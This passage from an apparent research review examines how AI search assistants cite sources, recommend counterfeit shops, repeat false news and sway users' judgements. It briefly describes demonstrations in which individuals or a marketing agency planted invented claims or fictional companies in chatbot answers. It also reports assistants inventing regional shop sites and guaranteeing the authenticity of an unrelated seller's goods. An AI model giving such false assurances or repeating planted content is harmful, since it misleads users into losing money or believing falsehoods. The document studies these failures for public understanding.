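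Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Most queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the first page of an ordinary search had 10.3 links. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in AI answers.

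The AI products did no better than Google and Bing on credibility, political neutrality or safety from malicious sites, even though they provided fewer than half as many links and could have been more selective. They tended to favour less popular sites with clearly structured pages and simple language, all features that a false page can easily have. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers and Gemini in 38%, which left users with no source to check.

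An AI answer may not match the reputable source it cites. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited pages, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation.

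Assistants also rarely tell users who is behind a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit in which NewsGuard collected 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. In 81 of them (48.2%), the chatbot cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The facts taken from these sites may still have been correct, and NewsGuard sells labels that would supply the missing information. Even so, an agent that doesn't know who owns a site can't tell whether two sites are independent.

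### Risky shops

Perplexity had the best sources in Vykopal and colleagues' study but did worst in a test of shopping answers. The two results are compatible because the study's percentages exclude unrated sites, and a fake shop would normally have no rating.

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites for 151 brands, including Birkenstock, Stüssy and Le Creuset. Two rounds produced 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in about 9% overall.

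At these rates, 1,000 answers would include about 90 that showed a risky site:

- 51 would recommend it as a place to shop.
- 31 would show it without comment.
- 8 would warn the user against it.

ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other two together warned users in about 3% of theirs. ChatGPT therefore seems to have identified many of these sites as dangerous, although it usually gave no warning.

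Podqi has a commercial interest in a high figure because it sells protection against the problem it measured. Its definition of "risky" is also broad, covering shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. People can't lose money at an abandoned address until a scammer acquires it, so the 9% isn't the share of answers that led to a working scam shop.

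Assistants gave risky addresses in 16% of their answers to questions about international delivery and regional sites. Sometimes an assistant invented a regional site for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones.

Regional questions are difficult partly because the correct answer is sometimes that the site doesn't exist. Automated fact-checkers similarly do worst on claims for which there is no evidence. An agent that needs a shop's address should therefore start from the brand's main website, which lists any regional shops, and accept that it may find none.

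Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. The companies may have improved their filters, or the search results may have changed, but outsiders can't tell which. Google and OpenAI replied that they keep improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that perfect accuracy doesn't exist.

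### False news stories

NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots did so in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and described this as a near doubling. Over the same year, the chatbots stopped refusing to answer, which makes the trend harder to interpret:

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
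|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Refused to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The shares of false and correct answers both rose. NewsGuard's broader measure also counted refusals as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. The 2024 chatbots did better if a false answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a refusal. When an agent is about to pay a stranger, a false answer is probably many times as bad, because after a refusal the user still has the money.

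A change in what a rate counts can also make a rise look like a fall. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) still covered both false claims and refusals to answer. For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gave a rate of more than 28% for false claims alone. Comparing this with the broader failure rate of 49% from August 2024 would suggest a large improvement, but the share of false answers had risen from 18% to more than 28%.

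Rankings of individual chatbots are less reliable than these averages. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 16.67%. If NewsGuard collected 30 answers from each, which would fit these percentages, Claude gave three false answers and Gemini five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Perplexity repeated false claims almost half the time, and the gap between it and Claude is too large to be due to chance. A year earlier, Perplexity had corrected every false claim. It did well in Vykopal and colleagues' study, but the two results are compatible. That study used different claims and rated the outlets Perplexity cited, while NewsGuard graded the answers, which can be wrong even when most of the cited outlets are reputable.

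The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested both AI assistants and ordinary search engines in July 2026. The search engines provide a useful comparison because a person without an assistant would have to search too, and may also find false pages. The researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread, and asked one neutral and one leading question about each.

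One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise. Across all the questions, chatbots corrected the false story roughly three-quarters of the time.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, though Google's summaries corrected most of the stories. Bing's summaries failed to correct most of the stories they covered, but they appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so that rate is based on fewer than 15 answers.

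Both definitions of failure are lenient, because a search engine passed with one good link among several false ones, and a chatbot passed if it expressed one doubt late in its answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a user who read only the first paragraph could have believed the story. NPR counted this answer as neither a correction nor a complete failure.

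Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first point is a good reason not to treat the results as overall error rates, but it barely weakens the comparison between chatbots and search engines, because both got the same questions.

Assistants can also get the news wrong when nobody has tried to deceive them. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, whatever the language or product. Checking a source's reliability can't prevent errors that the assistant introduces when summarizing it.

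### Deliberate seeding or thin coverage

An assistant may repeat propaganda because someone flooded the web with false pages in the hope that AI systems would find them. It may also do so because there is so little reliable reporting on the topic that false pages are most of what any search would find.

The many links to News Pravda and similar outlets in Vykopal and colleagues' study are consistent with deliberate seeding. But the assistants' answers alone don't show whether the publishers were trying to reach AI systems, human readers or both.

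Several findings are better explained by a shortage of reliable sources than by propaganda aimed at AI systems. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. In NPR's own test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates to search engines. The difference would probably be larger if propagandists had found a way to influence AI systems in particular. Podqi's results for small brands fit this pattern too, since fewer genuine pages mention those brands.

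Thin coverage can't be the whole explanation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims. A single accurate page is not always enough, either because the assistant doesn't find it or doesn't give it enough weight. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may help a lot once they are in a model's training data, but that doesn't help with a story from this week.

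The two explanations also overlap. A propagandist has the best chance of misleading an assistant on a topic that nobody else covers, and a government can create such topics by controlling its press. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. NPR's own test used only English, so it may have missed the languages in which assistants do worst.

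When few sources cover a claim, an agent can sometimes find more by searching in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories that had been corrected only in Turkish, and a chatbot found the correction. He also recommends asking the chatbot to recheck the evidence and sources after its first answer, which in his experience usually improves the result. Developers could build both steps into an agent, though Caulfield's experience is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

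An auditor can't establish what caused a particular error without knowing which pages the assistant opened and what it would have answered without them. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to correct a false story than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude. But some stories may have had more propaganda and fewer corrections, which would produce the same pattern even if Claude had ignored the bad sources. Anthropic could test this by removing the pages and running the question again, but outsiders can't do that with a closed product.

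### How questions and definitions change the percentages

An audit's result can change with the choice of questions, even if the product stays the same. Suppose 16% of answers about regional shops lead to a risky site, as in Podqi's test, and 6% of other answers do. The overall rate is then 6.5% if 5% of the questions are about regional shops, 9% if 30% are, and 13% if 70% are. Ordinary users probably ask about regional shops less often than a brand-protection company does, but only the assistants' makers know how often.

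Two Full Fact projects had different results. The August 2026 analysis tested models on false claims that were already spreading and found that multiple models produced misinformation. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions.

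The main problems in the ten-week project were that some chatbots presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An agent can make such errors without encountering any fake content, by applying information from a genuine page to the wrong date or place.

An assistant can also accept a false premise from its user. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that a tester for the consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest his £25,000 annual ISA allowance, the amount that people in Britain can save each year free of tax. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave investment advice without correcting the figure. This failure would count in an audit of wrong advice but not in one of fake sources.

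Results also depend on what is counted. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of shopping questions produced a repeatable factual conflict in a study by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. The startup put 220 questions about products such as laptops and mattresses to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each.

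The 86% is a share of questions, so the share of wrong answers could be much lower. If each of the eight versions were wrong on 22% of the questions, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong on 86% of them. This calculation assumes that every conflict involves a wrong answer, but two chatbots may also quote different prices because they looked at different shops. The study has a different purpose from Podqi's, since a wrong screen size is an error even if every page the chatbot read was honest.

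Repeating a test with the same questions can also overstate how much a product has improved. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google also updated some of its answers. A second test with those questions would show fewer failures even if the products had not improved on any others. Auditors can avoid this by keeping some questions secret and replacing the published ones, but then they can't be sure the new questions are equally difficult. One solution is to run old and new questions in the same week.

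### Demonstrations and real losses

Some public cases are demonstrations. Landymore reports that in one harmless test, a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a claim he had made up. The assistant had little to compare the claim with, because hardly anyone would have had a reason to write that he wasn't a champion. The test shows that an individual can plant a false claim in a commercial product's answers, but not that the same would work for a subject that many reliable sites cover.

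ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a larger demonstration by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. That was the highest result, so the typical rate may have been much lower. Fractl also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice. An auditor who asks each question only once could therefore miss many bad recommendations, or happen to catch a rare one. A personal agent can also repeat a product search and treat a shop that appears only once with more caution, although a shop that appears every time may still be fake.

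Neither demonstration measured harm to users. The copies of Russell & Bromley's website are more serious because criminals built them to take money. Android Authority, summarising a report in The Guardian, describes similar fake shops that used the name of the homeware retailer Dunelm. People who ordered from them lost money and exposed their payment details.

That shows the losses are real, but not how many of them ChatGPT caused. Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found the problem, showed that ChatGPT recommended such sites. The buyers may have reached them through ChatGPT, an advertisement, an ordinary search or a link from a friend. An investigator would need the conversation as well as the payment record to attribute a loss to an assistant.

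Podqi's test, by contrast, recorded thousands of answers but no purchases, so it can't show how many people followed a link or lost money. A rough estimate of the losses would also require knowing how often users ask such questions, how many of them visit the recommended shop, and how many of those pay. The assistants' makers could use their logs to estimate how often users ask. Banks and payment companies see the payments, but usually not what led the buyer to the shop. Banks could learn part of this by asking fraud victims how they found the seller.

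## Studies of how people use an agent's verdict

In recent experiments, people who saw an AI's verdict on a claim usually shifted their own judgement towards the verdict, even when it was wrong. Tracking data suggest that they rarely open the links that could reveal a mistake.

*Over-reliance* means following a wrong verdict, and *under-reliance* means disregarding a correct one. An experiment that measures both needs true and false items, with correct and wrong verdicts on each kind.

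### When the model doubts true headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw none.

The main measure was *discernment*, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's fact-checks than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

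ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other 2. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by almost 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. With so few headlines in each group, these numbers could depend on the particular stories.

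The human fact-checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT seldom confirmed those, which probably explains much of the gap. Distrust of ChatGPT may also have contributed, because participants who saw its fact-checks knew that it had written them, while the other group wasn't told who had written theirs.

Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on each headline. About half of them opened nearly all the verdicts, and the rest opened only 7 or 8 on average. People who opened a verdict were more likely to believe false headlines, even those that ChatGPT had correctly rejected. But they may have chosen to check headlines they were already inclined to believe, so the verdicts may not have caused the difference.

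### Newer models persuade in both directions

A model with web search gets many more true headlines right. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5. The participants then discussed each headline with a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. In the second, they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust:

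| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly rejecting a true headline lowered people's trust in it about as much as confirming it raised their trust. If "unverifiable" verdicts are left out, the first experiment's figures imply that an agent must label at least 51% of true headlines correctly to raise trust in them on average. These chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, so they helped overall. An agent that rejects unfamiliar news without searching could easily do worse.

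The study had no control group that rated headlines twice without talking to a chatbot in between, so part of the change may come from participants taking a second look or giving the answer that the researchers seemed to want.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped when ChatGPT had not: their chatbots had web search and instructions for fact-checking, the headlines were newer, and participants talked with the chatbot live instead of seeing screenshots. Their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences. In both studies, wrong verdicts misled people.

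Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, also found that AI fact-checks help. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, the fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Participants' reactions differed by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. In He and colleagues' study, however, a chatbot's political leaning made little difference. Those chatbots didn't have well-known names, so a brand's reputation may matter more than the slant of its sources.

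A persuasive model can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that talking to a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been disabled raised belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 points. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. An agent that discovers an error in an earlier verdict should therefore tell the user.

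Users probably won't learn to catch such errors just by talking to an agent. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the conversations it tested built no lasting skill in telling true from false.

### Labels and the implied truth effect

If an agent lists ten shops and puts a warning on one, the user may assume that the other nine have passed a check. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when only some false news headlines carried warnings, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate. The two experiments had 6,739 participants, and adding "Verified" tags to true stories eliminated the problem, according to MIT News.

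Explaining the labelling policy isn't enough to prevent the effect, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. An agent should therefore mark every shop as "checked", "not checked" or "suspicious", instead of marking only the suspicious ones.

Labels for AI content can have a similar side effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the EU and the US to judge claims in social media posts with either AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

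The labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI images. People judged 84.9% of these posts correctly when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups with labels also rejected more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, roughly equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 63% to 61%.

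Participants seem to have treated "AI-Generated" as a sign that the claim was false. The effect on true claims may be somewhat unusual, because the researchers found too few true posts with realistic AI images and instead wrote true captions for images from false posts. Even so, a shopping agent that shows an AI detector's result could steer its user away from an honest shop with an AI-generated picture and towards a fraudulent one with a stolen photograph.

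A label that names the actual problem may work better than one that only identifies content as AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which labels about a post's AI origin and labels about its potential to mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the second kind discouraged sharing more. For a shop, the label "this photo also appears on another seller's site" is more useful than "AI-generated".

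Labels may also change what people think of a text without weakening its influence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), readers were less confident that an article about universal basic income was accurate when a notice attributed it to ChatGPT, but the notice otherwise had limited effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were almost equally persuasive whether the label named an expert AI model, a policy expert or no author.

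### Expressing doubt and giving reasons

An agent that can't verify something should say so, but users may not suspend judgement in response. When ChatGPT was unsure about false headlines, people became more likely to believe them. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines almost as much as a verdict of "false" lowered trust in false ones. An agent could reduce the confusion by stating what it looked for and what is missing, such as "I found no reviews outside the shop's own site", although these experiments didn't test such wording.

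He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detailed fact-checks, or explanations of how a warning came about, had more effect than bare labels. But a good explanation should also help people notice when the verdict is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) can test whether explanations do this. Participants accept or decline an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with two evidence documents, while the researchers vary the type of explanation, the AI's stated certainty and whether the verdict is correct. An explanation that increased acceptance of correct and wrong verdicts equally would only make the AI more persuasive.

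### Reported trust and observed clicks

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 60% read AI summaries in search results, while about half used chatbots and 13% used them for news.

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). A third of these users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a source is. In a 2025 survey of the general public reported by Press Gazette, 9% said they would use a chatbot to check information they suspected was false, while 38% would go to a news source they trusted.

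Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, though trust is higher among chatbot users (44%) than among everyone else (17%). Some people still use chatbots for news despite distrusting them. According to Pew Research Center, about half of the Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24% find it easy to tell what is true.

People also check sources less often than they say they do. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025. They clicked a link in the AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had a summary.

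The gap between the Reuters Institute's survey and such tracking data looks large, although the Institute considers them broadly in line. If a third of people clicked on one summary in five and nobody else ever clicked, the rate would still be about 7%. The countries differ, and Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries didn't necessarily cause the difference, because they appear more often for questions and long searches, which may need fewer clicks anyway.

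How much people say they trust an agent is weak evidence of how they use it. They may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible. A general question about trust also doesn't distinguish between choosing a film and sending £400 to a stranger. People who trust answers may also check them more. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of those who trusted AI search answers said they often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them.

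People also mean different things by "checking" a news story. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* (2026), 82% of adults said they at least sometimes do their own research on a news story, but 72% counted using a search engine as research. Someone who searches may read only the AI summary, so an agent should put the decisive evidence in its message instead of relying on the user to open a link.

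### Who should set the standards

Somebody has to decide which sources an agent trusts and how much evidence it needs before it warns the user. One argument for letting users decide is that they face different risks. One shopper may never want to pay an unknown seller, while another likes small boutiques and accepts an occasional loss. Letting users choose also prevents one company from deciding for everyone.

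The main worry is that people will choose agents that filter out unwelcome facts. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Both chatbots labelled most headlines correctly and lowered trust in false ones. But the researchers had told both to cite a fact-checking site whenever possible, and a user with full control could remove that rule. A reasonable compromise would be to let users choose their preferred sources but have the agent always look for contrary evidence.

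An agent can adapt to its user without becoming less accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a model moved 3.5 times as far towards the correct answer as the control group.

If developers decide how agents judge content, a few companies' standards could shape what millions of people believe. ChatGPT alone reaches 44% of American adults, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If it wrongly rejects a true story, many people may get the same wrong answer, whereas independent advisers would make different mistakes. Those who configure such models could gain disproportionate influence over public debate, He and colleagues warn.

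Companies' standards can also lead to different verdicts. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's data, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 53% of the posts that both rated. On 14%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. This doesn't prove that either is biased, since human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time on a sample of posts.

Outside raters could make agents less dependent on one company's judgement. The University of Oxford's *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity* describes a system that starts with combined ratings from several nonpartisan organisations, then updates each site's rating according to the accuracy of its evidence and its links to other sites. The developer would still have to choose the raters, and the dispute over NewsGuard shows that raters can come under political pressure.

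Showing an outside rating next to the agent's verdict may not be enough to offset the verdict's influence. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which ChatGPT's credibility assessments had more influence than labels from GroundNews. However, the labels described political bias, so they gave readers less direct information about whether a headline was accurate.

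Existing laws mainly cover disclosure. The EU and China both require labels on AI-generated content, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note. A law that listed reliable sources would give governments power over what agents tell people. Many Americans would probably object, since 67% have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten also lack confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A law could instead require developers to publish how their agents choose sources and how often those agents wrongly reject true claims. Outsiders could then check a company's standards without the government writing them.
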